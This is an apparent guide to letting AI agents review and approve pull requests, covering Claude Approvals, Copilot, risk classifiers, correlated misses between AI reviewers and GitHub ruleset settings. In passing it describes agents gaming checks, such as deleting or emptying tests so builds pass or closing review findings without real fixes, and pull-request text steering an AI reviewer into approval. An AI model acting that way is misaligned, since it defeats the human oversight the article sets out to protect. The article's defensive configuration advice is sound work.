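*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a process in which several agents search for bugs in parallel and other agents then check each finding by voting on it. According to @IT, the reviewer posts a finding only if enough agents agree, and leaves out remarks that are only about style. It labels the rest "Important", "Nit" (a minor point) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was there before the pull request). A separate review looks for security problems. On this team, any open finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason.

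The vote removes false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that no agent noticed, and a strict vote may discard a real bug that is hard to demonstrate. Developers face a similar tradeoff when they set the effort level of a local review. Osmani explains that the lowest level shows only the most certain findings, and higher levels add less certain ones. A team that treats a clean review as grounds for approval should generally choose a higher level, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed bug may reach users.

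Code Review took about 20 minutes on average at its launch, InfoQ (2026) reported. At that point a slow review delayed only advice, but when an approval depends on the review, each rerun can delay the merge.

### An agent that fixes but can't approve

PR Steward handles failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments, but it can't approve or merge anything. After each push, it posts a comment that explains what it changed and how to undo it. Developers can give it instructions in comments or stop it with `@claude stop`.

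The agent that edits the code does not also approve it, but this separation is weaker than separation between two people. Anthropic supplies both agents, and the fixing agent can change what the approval depends on. If a policy lets Claude approve a change once Code Review passes, the fixing agent can make the change eligible for approval by resolving the last finding. A poor fix could pass review without correcting the underlying fault. Teams can reduce this risk by requiring a person to review a pull request when an agent closed an "Important" finding without changing the code.

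According to Osmani, by default `/ship` reads comments from the developer, people with write access to the repository and Anthropic's GitHub app. A developer can add another bot by name, and Claude then checks that bot's comments against the code before acting on them.

### The policy file

A Claude Approvals policy is a list of rules in the repository file `.claude/approvals.yml`. Each rule specifies which files it covers, how many people must approve, and whether Claude may approve or only comment. Anthropic's documentation suggests requiring two people for billing code, and one person for test data once Code Review has passed.

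If several rules apply to a pull request, the strictest one is used. For example, if an agent fixes a billing bug and updates the test data in the same pull request, the whole pull request needs approval from two people, although the test data alone would have needed only one. A rule covering every file therefore sets a minimum for the repository. A team that wants light rules for documentation has to keep its general rule light too, or limit that rule to other folders.

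Rules can also depend on facts about the pull request, such as its size, who opened it and which branch it would merge into. They can use classifiers too, in which a model answers a question the team has written in plain language, such as how risky the change is. But rules can't depend on test results, so the tests still have to be required checks in GitHub.

Anthropic calls each required person a "seat", and the author can fill one. With two seats, the author and one colleague are enough. This roughly matches GitHub's ordinary rule of one required approval, since GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. With one seat, the author alone is enough, so a developer who uses `/ship` could presumably fill it on a change that an agent wrote and she never read. A rule can also set no seats, which lets a bot's pull request merge without any person. A team that wants independent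 review can write a rule that requires someone other than the author, and should do so wherever its auditors expect separation of duties.

Code Review runs before Claude's approval only if the rule makes the approval depend on it. Otherwise, the approval means only that the change matched the rule.

### How much a classifier should decide

The Claude Code team uses a classifier to place each change in a risk tier. According to @IT, the tiers work like this:

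| Risk | Typical changes | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for review by another person even if the tier doesn't require one, and changes to some file paths always need human review. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

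The second classifier can only add reviewers, so its mistakes take up review time. The first is riskier because a change it wrongly rates as low no longer needs a person's approval. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (2026), the engineer Daine Mawer argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. The policy in the five-pull-request example above follows this rule, which is safer but saves less time, since a person still has to approve every change outside the paths the team has already declared safe. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a team that can switch off a bad feature quickly, as the Claude Code team can.

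Mawer's other objection is to Anthropic's permissive starter policy, which he says leaves the files that steer agents unguarded. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for itself, but it could loosen them for the next one. An edit to `REVIEW.md` could also tell the reviewer to ignore a whole class of faults. Anthropic is more careful with `/ship`, which Osmani notes won't automatically commit changes to `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` or anything in the `.claude` and `.github` folders. Teams should require a named person's approval for changes to the same files.

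### The approval or the hand-over

Claude Approvals reports its decision as a check on the pull request and posts a comment with its reasons. If the policy allows, Claude also submits an approving review, which GitHub can count toward the number of approvals a branch requires. Otherwise the title of the check shows what is missing, for example "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". A change to payments code may need review by a particular expert, in which case a team can also require a code owner's approval in GitHub.

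The check blocks a merge only if the team has made it a required check. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which the check shows what the policy would decide but Claude doesn't approve anything. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues."

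Observe-only mode can still change how a repository works. In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer forum, the user ryanvale explains that automatic Code Review usually stops for a pull request if the policy covers every file it changes, unless the matching rule mentions Code Review. A team that tries out a policy could therefore lose the AI review it already had. ryanvale adds that the check usually ends as "neutral" in this mode, which GitHub treats as passing, so someone who sees it pass may assume that an AI has reviewed the code. The trial can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for classifiers and for any Code Review that the policy triggers.

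### When new commits arrive

An approval covers the code as it stood when the reviewer read it. If an agent pushes another fix after Claude or Copilot approves a pull request, somebody has to decide whether the approval still holds. GitHub says that new commits dismiss Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's", and that a developer can then request another review. But GitHub dismisses people's approvals automatically only where administrators have turned that setting on, so a team should confirm that it is on before relying on new commits to dismiss Copilot's approval.

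Claude Approvals gives a team two results, a check and an approving review. GitHub attaches each check to a particular commit, so a required check has to run again when someone pushes new code. An approving review can remain in effect after a new commit if the repository doesn't dismiss old approvals. Teams can see how both behave by approving a harmless pull request and then pushing another harmless commit to it.

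This matters more with agents because they push often. If every push triggers a full review, a pull request with five small fixes could wait well over an hour for reviews alone. Some teams will be tempted to keep the first approval and skip the later reviews. It would be better for the agent to finish its fixes before the final review starts.

### Copilot and other products

Copilot's approvals are a public preview. GitHub and Anthropic give control of AI approvals to different people:

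| | Claude Approvals | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can turn it on | Anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch, once the setup is complete | Administrators of the enterprise, organization or repository |
| Who can turn it off for everyone | An owner of the Claude organization | An enterprise or organization administrator |
| What limits its approvals | File paths, facts about the pull request and classifiers | File paths that a repository administrator chooses |
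| Where it is available | Claude Team and Enterprise plans, for repositories on github.com | Paid Copilot plans, including individual ones |

Copilot approvals are easier to control centrally. An enterprise administrator can keep them off everywhere, and an organization's administrators can turn them on for selected repositories or leave the choice to each repository. With Claude Approvals, two engineers may be able to turn the feature on if one opens a pull request with a policy file and the other approves it. An organization that wants to make this decision centrally should restrict who can merge that file. If an owner of the Claude organization turns Approvals off, a new policy file doesn't turn it back on.

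Claude's rules can be more precise than Copilot's. For example, a Copilot administrator can exclude the login folder but may not be able to exclude changes of more than 500 lines. Copilot also reviews pull requests that its own coding agent opened, so one product can both write a change and give the approval that lets it merge.

Judging by the vendors' descriptions, neither product comes with a list of changes that it can never approve in any repository, so teams have to write their own. Some organizations can't use Claude Approvals, including those that have Anthropic's Zero Data Retention or HIPAA settings or manage their own encryption keys. Many of these handle sensitive data, so they may have been among the last to allow AI approvals anyway.

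Cursor, Qodo and GitLab also sell AI code review. Before buying any of these products, a team should find out whether the AI's verdict counts as a formal approval or only as a comment, who can change that, and whether a new commit cancels an approval.

### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare's in-house system sends a change to up to seven specialist AI reviewers, and a coordinator combines their findings into one review. A specialist can work from short, detailed instructions, whereas a single reviewer has to look for every kind of problem at once. The coordinator removes duplicate complaints, but it can also wrongly drop a correct security finding from the review.

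Such a system needs a rule for failures. If the security reviewer times out, the missing report can look the same as a clean one. When the AI only comments, the coordinator can post the reports it has and note the gap, but when the AI approves changes, a missing report should count as a refusal and the change should go to a person. An outage at the model's supplier would then send every change to people at once, so the team might let a second model take over before falling back on human review.

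Cloudflare also lets engineers override the AI's verdict with a single comment. Engineers need this when production is down and the AI objects to the fix. But such an easy override could become a habit, so a team should record who used it and why, and review the code afterwards.

### Approving and blocking

A team can make an AI's review a required check, so that the AI can block a merge but only a person can approve it. In Claude Approvals, a team can do this by setting every rule so that Claude only comments, requiring approval from at least one person other than the author, and making Code Review's findings block the merge.

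If the AI can only block changes, a person may still catch a defect it misses. If the AI can approve them, only the team's tests and staged releases remain to catch it. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, the AI catches half of them, and a person catches half of those that remain. Ten defects get through if the AI approves alone, and five if a person must also approve. At ten minutes per human review, the team spends about 167 hours to stop those five additional defects, or 33 hours for each one.

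That is well worth it for payments code but probably not for documentation, where few defects would be serious. The estimate also assumes that people are as likely to catch a defect the AI missed as any other defect. If they tend to miss the same defects as the AI, catching each one will take more human review. And people may read less carefully once they see that the AI has passed a change, which would weaken human review even where it was meant only to add protection.

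A blocking check is also simpler to introduce. A company that already requires human approval can add one without changing its written controls or asking its auditor to accept a new kind of approver. However, most teams consider AI approvals because they want to shorten the queue for human review, and a blocking check doesn't do that.

### Common ways for the step to fail

An AI reviewer's verdict can be ambiguous. "Looks good, but consider handling the empty case" might describe a minor improvement or a bug that crashes the program. A hurried colleague may mistake Copilot's informal assessment for an approval. Teams that build their own approver should make it choose from a short list of verdicts and, as Mirage does, treat anything other than a clear approval as a refusal.

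Agents can also get stuck correcting each other. A reviewer might ask for an extra check on some input, which the fixing agent adds, only for it to be flagged as redundant in the next review. Each round costs money and may make the code worse. In Claude Ship, `/ship` stops watching after seven days and administrators can cap spending, but two agents can do a lot of pointless work within those limits. A team could send the pull request to a person after two or three rounds. When a complaint keeps coming back, Anthropic's Claude Code team changes its source, such as an automated style rule or its agents' instructions.

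Text inside a pull request can also mislead an AI reviewer into approving a change that it should have rejected.

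## Whether AI reviewers miss what AI authors get wrong

An AI reviewer can also approve a faulty change when nobody is trying to mislead it. Suppose a coding agent writes code for a billing report and treats the amounts from a payment provider as dollars, although the provider sends cents, so every total is a hundred times too high. The agent's tests contain the same mistake, so they pass. If a model from the same family reviews the change, it may also read the amounts as dollars and approve the change.

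Correlated misses are defects that two checkers both overlook more often than chance would predict. How much an AI review adds to agent-written code depends largely on how often these misses occur.

### The miss rate on one author's defects

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of defects it fails to notice, and an average rate can mislead a team if the reviewer misses more defects from some authors than from others. Suppose a team tests a reviewer on 100 known defects from its engineers and 100 from its coding agent, and the reviewer misses 20 of the engineers' defects and 40 of the agent's. The average miss rate is 30%, but a team whose code comes mostly from the agent should expect a rate closer to 40%.

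The rate can also change when the team switches agents. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human-written code with code from several model families and concludes that the kinds of faults depend on the model. In Python and Java, the models' code triggered more vulnerability warnings than human code did, while in C the human code had more of the severe memory-safety warnings. The same reviewer may therefore do well on one agent's code and worse on another's.

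### What two reviewers miss together

Suppose two reviewers check the same set of defects, with miss rates m1 and m2, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share of defects that both miss is:

joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

The product m1 × m2 is the share of defects that both reviewers would miss if their misses were unrelated. The rest of the formula adds the extra overlap. If r is 0, the reviewers miss defects independently. If r is positive, each reviewer is more likely to miss a defect that the other missed. The value of r can reach 1 only if both miss exactly the same defects.

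The table shows what happens to 100 defects when reviewers A and B each miss 30% of them.

| Correlation r | Defects that both miss | Of A's 30 misses, how many B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.3 | about 15 | about 15 |
| 0.5 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, reviewer B still misses 30% of all defects, but it misses about 65% of those that reviewer A missed. The 65% figure is the relevant one when a team adds B as a further check.

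A team choosing a reviewer to pair with reviewer A should consider its miss rate as well as how strongly its misses correlate with A's. A reviewer that misses 10% of defects leaves about 7 of every 100 uncaught when paired with A at r = 0.3. One that misses 30% leaves 9, even if its misses are fully independent of A's.

### Programs that failed together

The hope that separate authors will make different mistakes predates AI code review. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

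*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some students had made equivalent mistakes without working together. Knight and Leveson noted that they had tested only one application, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

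Sharing a specification and a difficult problem was enough to correlate the students' errors. AI models may also share training data and design, which would give them more reasons to make the same errors.

### Shared errors among AI models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

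The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others, as an AI reviewer might. The judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones. The reviewer in the billing example fails the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias using a different measure, how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain. They asked nine models to judge free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Like Kim and colleagues,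 the researchers found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

These studies used exam questions, where a model can be wrong in only a few ways. They also mostly measured whether two models give the same wrong answer, rather than r, the tendency to fail on the same items. They are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they don't give a miss rate for code.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is a reason to be careful with reviewers that post a finding only when several agents agree, as Anthropic's does. Unlike on an exam, a team reviewing code can often check a lone objection, for example by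 writing a test that fails if the objection is right, so it may be able to use a dissenting model better than a vote can.

### Vulnerabilities in human-written and AI-written code

*Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025, since published in *Empirical Software Engineering*) tested AI reviewers on code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. The researchers ran scanners over 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. Of these, 25 were in code supplied by users, which the researchers treat as human-written, and 31 were in AI-generated code. They then asked three models to find and fix security problems in the affected files.

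| Reviewing model | Found in users' code | Found in AI-generated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

Belozerov and colleagues conclude that all three models did slightly better on human-written code, but in their itemized results, which the table counts, only GPT-5 did. Their summary lists 22 finds in users' code for GPT-4.1, which matches neither the itemized results nor the model's total of 46. The AI-generated code came almost entirely from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so if OpenAI's models shared blind spots, GPT-4.1 might also be expected to do worse on it. It did slightly better, as did Claude. GPT-5's result is consistent with shared assumptions, but the numbers are too small to establish them, since three more finds in the AI-generated code would have closed its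 gap. In an earlier round in October 2024, GPT-4o found 80% of the vulnerabilities in users' code and only 45% of those in AI-generated code, so the gap may be shrinking. However, they warn that their data was public between the two rounds and that newer models may have trained on it.

In the itemized results, GPT-4.1 missed 10 of the 56 vulnerabilities, GPT-5 missed 12 and Claude missed 11. Each pair of models shared seven or eight misses, compared with about two if their misses were independent. By the formula above, r is about 0.67 for the two OpenAI models, 0.51 for Claude and GPT-5, and 0.71 for Claude and GPT-4.1. A few of the shared misses look like the same fault in near-copies of one file, which probably raises these values. Even so, Claude, which comes from a different company, missed most of what the OpenAI models missed.

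### Another vendor's model

The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer model from a different company. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this on code. The researchers gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review both sets of solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected one, which the researchers scored on hidden tests.

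| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts | Fixed | Still faulty | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Claude left 21% of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts uncorrected, while GPT-5.5 left 36% uncorrected. Claude may have done better partly because it was the stronger programmer, rather than only because it was a different model. It solved 91% of the problems alone, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten faulty drafts than Claude did, and it broke 13 working programs. In the cases the researchers read by hand, harmful reviews tended to replace a sound design with a new one, while helpful reviews repaired a single flaw.

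These were short, self-contained puzzles, so the results may differ for changes to a large codebase. Still, the broken programs are a reason to keep the reviewer from rewriting code. A reviewer that only comments can also be wrong, but the author can reject a bad suggestion and tests may catch it.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.31, lower than in the vulnerability study but well above zero.

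The mixed pair did much better than two reviews by Claude, which together found only 64 errors. But Claude's results varied a lot, from 56 errors in one run to 37 and 29 in two others. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the gap wasn't statistically significant. The mixed pair's advantage may therefore come more from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer than from it being a different model from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored lower than a fresh session of Claude.

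Song's paper is a single-author preprint. An automatic matcher decided whether a finding counted, and it could count a comment that only pointed to the right line. The records of the same-model reviews also can't be checked against the original output. I would treat the paper's numbers as a rough indication that another good model adds something.

A reviewer model from another vendor also raises false alarms of its own. In Song's data, the most common mistake specific to cross-model review was flagging a real tool or feature as non-existent, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A team could avoid some of these false alarms by giving the reviewer a current list of its packages.

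Few teams seem to use a different AI product to review agent-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified about 2.8 million public pull requests by coding agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The same product had written and reviewed 208,145 pull requests, while 45,269 had a review from a different product. Among pull requests that got an AI review, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own and Claude Code reviewed 0.5% of its own.

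Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data give some evidence against the idea that products review their own code more leniently. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58–65% more comments per pull request on their own product's code than on code by others, and OpenAI's Codex left about the same number on both. However, a small group of heavily commented pull requests accounts for much of the difference, and the changes weren't matched for size or language. The number of comments also doesn't show whether a reviewer found the defects. They say they can't test for shared failures, because public records don't include the underlying model or the true defects.

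They also point out that two products may run the same model, and one product may run several. A company that buys a second product to get an independent review should ask which models each one uses.

### A fresh session

A simpler option is to keep the same model but start a new session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that led to the design. Song found little benefit from this. Reviews in fresh sessions had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh one. Starting a new session may be more useful for avoiding that decline than for finding new kinds of defects.

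Still, a model can often find faults in code it wrote itself. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification, a mathematical method of proving properties of code, to confirm vulnerabilities in AI-generated programs. The models produced vulnerable code in 55.8% of cases, yet when asked to review it, they identified 70 of 89 proven vulnerabilities. They evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it while writing. A new session can help with that kind of lapse, but it is less likely to help with the billing report, where the reviewer would need to know something the author didn't.

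A new review session can give a different result partly by chance. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, ran a security reviewer repeatedly on code from four Claude models and found that it reached its most common verdict only about 81% of the time. A change that fails review may pass on the next attempt without any edits. If an AI's approval counts toward a merge, a team shouldn't let an author rerun the review until it passes.

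### Running the code

Reading code and running it may fail in different ways, and a failed test gives the reviewer information that doesn't depend on its own reading of the code. Dolcetti et al. (2026) found that models were very poor at detecting faults in generated code but could often repair it when given failed tests or reports of possible vulnerabilities. The models in the vulnerability study above did much better at detection, but the researchers had told them to look for security problems.

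The reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment couldn't run anything, and the researchers expect that a reviewer with that ability would do better. For example, before submitting a rewrite, it could check whether the rewrite breaks a working solution.

Running the code won't reveal a mistake if the test repeats the author's assumption. The billing agent's own tests pass because they use dollar amounts. A recorded response from the payment provider would expose the error, whichever model ran the test. A test is independent when its expected result comes from a source such as a real transaction, an older version of the program or a customer's complaint. A reviewing agent that invents its own test data may repeat the mistake.

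### Fixed-rule tools

Scanners such as CodeQL search code for known dangerous patterns, so a plausible explanation in the pull request doesn't affect their results. In Belozerov and colleagues' study, all three models missed the same six vulnerabilities that a scanner had flagged. Scanners can therefore catch some vulnerabilities that several models miss, but the study can't show how many scanners miss, because its sample contained only vulnerabilities that scanners had found.

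*Broken by Default* found that six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of the vulnerabilities that the researchers had proven. A scanner with such a high miss rate adds little, even if it may be almost completely independent of an AI reviewer. The billing error would get past both, since neither dividing by 100 nor failing to do so is a dangerous pattern.

Scanners are well suited to checking agents' repairs. Surikov had a model fix the vulnerabilities in its own code, then reran CodeQL and another scanner. The fixes introduced new vulnerabilities in 15–22% of cases. It is practical to run scanners after every push, and a team can make them required checks.

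Scanners and models also raise false alarms. Belozerov and colleagues describe a file containing one harmless line that wrote a message to an error log, and the models reported several kinds of vulnerability in it. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers compare AI to an oversensitive fire alarm. Every added checker brings more such warnings, and a team that gets too many will start to ignore them.

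### A person

People may know things that aren't in any model or repository. An engineer who has worked with the payment provider knows that it sends amounts in cents and may spot the billing error in seconds. An engineer who has never used it would probably read the same plausible code and passing tests and approve the change.

Human reviewers share blind spots too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, people who wrote programs separately still made some of the same mistakes. Colleagues who learned the system from the same documentation may share its errors, and Yu and colleagues found that experienced reviewers of agents' work tend to comment less. None of the studies above measured how often people and AI reviewers miss the same defects, so we can't assume that r is zero for a person.

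The earlier estimate of human review time assumed that the person and the AI miss defects independently, so the person stopped five defects that the AI had let through, at about 33 hours of review each. If r is 0.5, the person stops only 2.5, at about 67 hours each. That may still be worthwhile for payments code, but it makes routine human review harder to justify.

A team can lower the correlation by giving the human approver a different task from the AI reviewer's. The author, human or agent, can list what the change assumes about other systems, such as units, time zones, permissions and data formats. Someone who knows those systems can then check the list before seeing the AI's findings. This is a better use of time than rereading a diff the AI has already passed, which only repeats the AI's task. An agent's list may omit implicit assumptions, so the approver should also look at each place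 where the change exchanges data with another system.

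## Repository settings that enforce the rule

A policy can require the engineer responsible for login to approve every login change, but the rule is enforced only if the platform blocks the change from merging without that approval. An administrator therefore has to turn each rule in the policy into a setting, and most of these settings guarantee less than their names suggest.

### Branch protection or rulesets

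GitHub has two systems for restricting what can merge. The older one, classic branch protection, uses rules that each cover every branch whose name matches a pattern. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that only one such rule can apply to a branch at a time, so it can be hard to tell which one is in force when several match. Administrators can also merge without meeting the rule unless someone turns on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings".

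Rulesets, the newer system, can be layered, so a change may have to satisfy several at once. Anyone who can read a repository can also read its rulesets, which makes them easier to audit, but only administrators and people with a specific permission can edit them. Using rulesets in a private repository requires a paid plan.

The administrator creates a branch ruleset, targets the default branch and sets the ruleset's status to Active. The first rule to select requires a pull request before merging. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, this rule alone doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request.

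### A number of approvals or a person's approval

The next setting is the number of required approvals. Anthropic's course page on code review warns that requiring one approval doesn't prove a second person has looked at each change, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the total. Many teams require one approval and assume that a person gave it. If an administrator turns on Copilot's approvals, the approval may come from Copilot instead, and the ruleset will look the same as before.

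The course page's remedy is to require review from code owners, give every path an owner, and make sure that the owners are people. A bot's approval then can't satisfy the requirement. This works only if the code owner file is right, and three mistakes can weaken it:

- Some files have no owner, so a change to them needs no owner's approval. A catch-all entry for the whole repository prevents this.
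- A path has too many owners. Approval from any one of them is enough, so if the login folder lists both the security team and all engineers, any engineer can approve a login change.
- The file has no owner of its own. It sits in the repository, and an edit to it changes who must approve later changes.

Since November 2025, rulesets have provided a second way to require a person's approval. An administrator can name up to 15 teams, choose the files each one covers, and require up to 10 approvals from each. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the examples of one approval from the data platform team for SQL files and two from the security team for authentication code. The code owner file can't require two approvals from the same team. The required-team rule is also stored in the repository's or organization's settings, so a pull request can't change it.

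GitHub recommends keeping code owners to record who owns what, name individuals as reviewers, and request optional reviews. A ruleset can also request an optional review by requiring zero approvals from a team, which adds the team to the pull request without blocking the merge.

Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, publishes the shortest instructions for requiring a person to approve every change. All trusted human approvers go in one GitHub team, and the main branch requires one approval from that team. Classic branch protection has no setting for requiring a specific team's approval, so repositories that still use it have to list the human team as owner of every file and require code owner review.

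Both methods depend on who belongs to the team. If someone adds a service account to the team, the rule no longer requires a person, even though the ruleset and the code owner file haven't changed. The people who manage team membership therefore have as much power over the policy as those who edit the rules. Agents also must not have access to human approvers' credentials, because GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person.

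Requiring a human owner's approval for every file rules out AI approval. This suits a team that wants a person to approve every change, but a team that sets approval rules by risk has to exempt its low-risk files. GitHub's required-team rule allows this with exclusion patterns, which begin with an exclamation mark.

### Approvals after new commits

GitHub decides whether a new commit should cancel an approval by comparing the current diff with the diff at the time of approval. With automatic dismissal on, an approval means that the reviewer approved the changes that will merge, though the rest of the program may have changed since then.

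The setting can also dismiss approvals when nobody has edited the pull request, because updating the branch or merging a related pull request can change the diff. On a busy repository, reviewers may have to approve the same work several times, and the team will be tempted to turn dismissal off.

GitHub has a milder option that keeps older approvals but requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. If a pull request needs three approvals and the author pushes a small fix, one reviewer has to approve again instead of all three. The option also prevents a reviewer who pushes her own correction from being the only person to approve it. GitHub says dismissing older approvals is safer for teams worried about unapproved content entering an approved pull request.

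With coding agents, the milder option is weaker than it looks because it only compares accounts. If an agent pushes the last commit from its own account, the engineer who told it what to write counts as "someone else". The fresh approval also may not have to come from a person. I would use dismissal for any repository where agents push, and add the milder option.

A reviewer can also block a pull request by requesting changes. The block lasts until that reviewer approves, but by default anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, and coding agents often have write access. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams and apps. An organization that relies on human objections should allow only people to dismiss them.

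Another setting blocks merging until someone marks every comment on the pull request as resolved. The mark shows only that an account resolved the comment, and that account may be the agent's. GitHub lets people record why they resolved a Copilot comment (GitHub, 2026), which gives later readers a little more to judge by.

### Required checks and the merge queue

A required check confirms that a test or scan with a particular name reported an acceptable result. GitHub accepts "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "successful", so a check that finds nothing to examine will let the change through. A team that writes its own check should make it fail when it can't determine whether the change passes.

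A check's name doesn't show where its result came from. Any person or integration with write access can set the state of a check, so GitHub lets administrators select the app that must report it. They should do this for every required check, especially one that decides how much human review a change needs.

Two other rules cover gaps that ordinary checks leave:

- The code scanning rule blocks a merge if the scanner finds a serious enough problem, hasn't finished, or isn't configured for the repository. Removing the scanner therefore doesn't remove the requirement.
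- The coverage rule, still a public preview, blocks a merge if the tests exercise too little of the code or if the share has dropped too far compared with the default branch. It can catch an agent that deletes tests to make a build pass. It can't catch one that replaces them with tests that run the code and check nothing.

GitHub can also require a branch to include the latest shared code before it merges. Authors then have to keep updating their branches, and each update can dismiss approvals. A merge queue gives the same protection without these updates by testing each pull request together with the changes ahead of it in the queue. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that an administrator can't set the merge queue rule for a whole organization, so each repository needs its own.

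The merge queue checks that the combined code passes its tests, but it neither adds nor removes approvals. Charlie Labs says auto-merge and the merge queue both wait for the approvals that the rules require, but advises teams to verify this in their own repository.

### Who can skip the rules

Each ruleset has a bypass list of the roles, teams and apps that may skip it. Since May 2026, an administrator can also add a single user or service account (GitHub, 2026). Before that, some administrators created a team or role just to give one account a bypass.

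GitHub offers two kinds of bypass, which leave different evidence. A standard bypass requires the person to choose to skip the rules, and it shows up prominently in the audit record. An exemption skips the rules silently, and GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends it for trusted automation that makes many changes. An audit record with no bypasses therefore doesn't prove that every change met the rules, so auditors should also ask for the list of exempt accounts.

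Some vendors ask customers to exempt their merge tools from GitHub's rules. Mergify's documentation tells customers who use rulesets to exempt it from every ruleset on the branches it handles, because its merge queue updates some of those branches directly. Mergify reads the customer's GitHub rules and applies them itself, but it doesn't handle every type of rule. Mergify's *Honor GitHub ruleset required reviewers* (June 2026) announced that the tool now waits for approvals from required teams, about seven months after GitHub introduced the rule requiring them. Customers who adopted that rule early may have assumed it already applied to every merge. Before exempting a tool, a company should list which of its rules the tool enforces and test each one.

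Anthropic's course page advises turning bypass off. Most companies will still want a way to release an urgent fix at night, and layered rulesets can provide one through a narrow bypass. In an example from GitHub (2023), one ruleset requires a pull request and has no bypass, while a second requires passing checks but lets a trusted bot skip them. The bot still can't push straight to the branch. A company can use the same structure to let its on-call engineers skip a broken test in an emergency, but not a colleague's approval.

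### Pull requests that agents open

Under a rule specific to GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, an engineer who asks for a change can't supply any of the approvals the repository requires. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that another reviewer must approve. This treats the person who prompted the agent as the author, as separation of duties requires. But the rule doesn't require the other reviewer to be human. If the repository also lets Copilot approve, the required approval might come from Copilot, unless a required team or code owner rule calls for a person.

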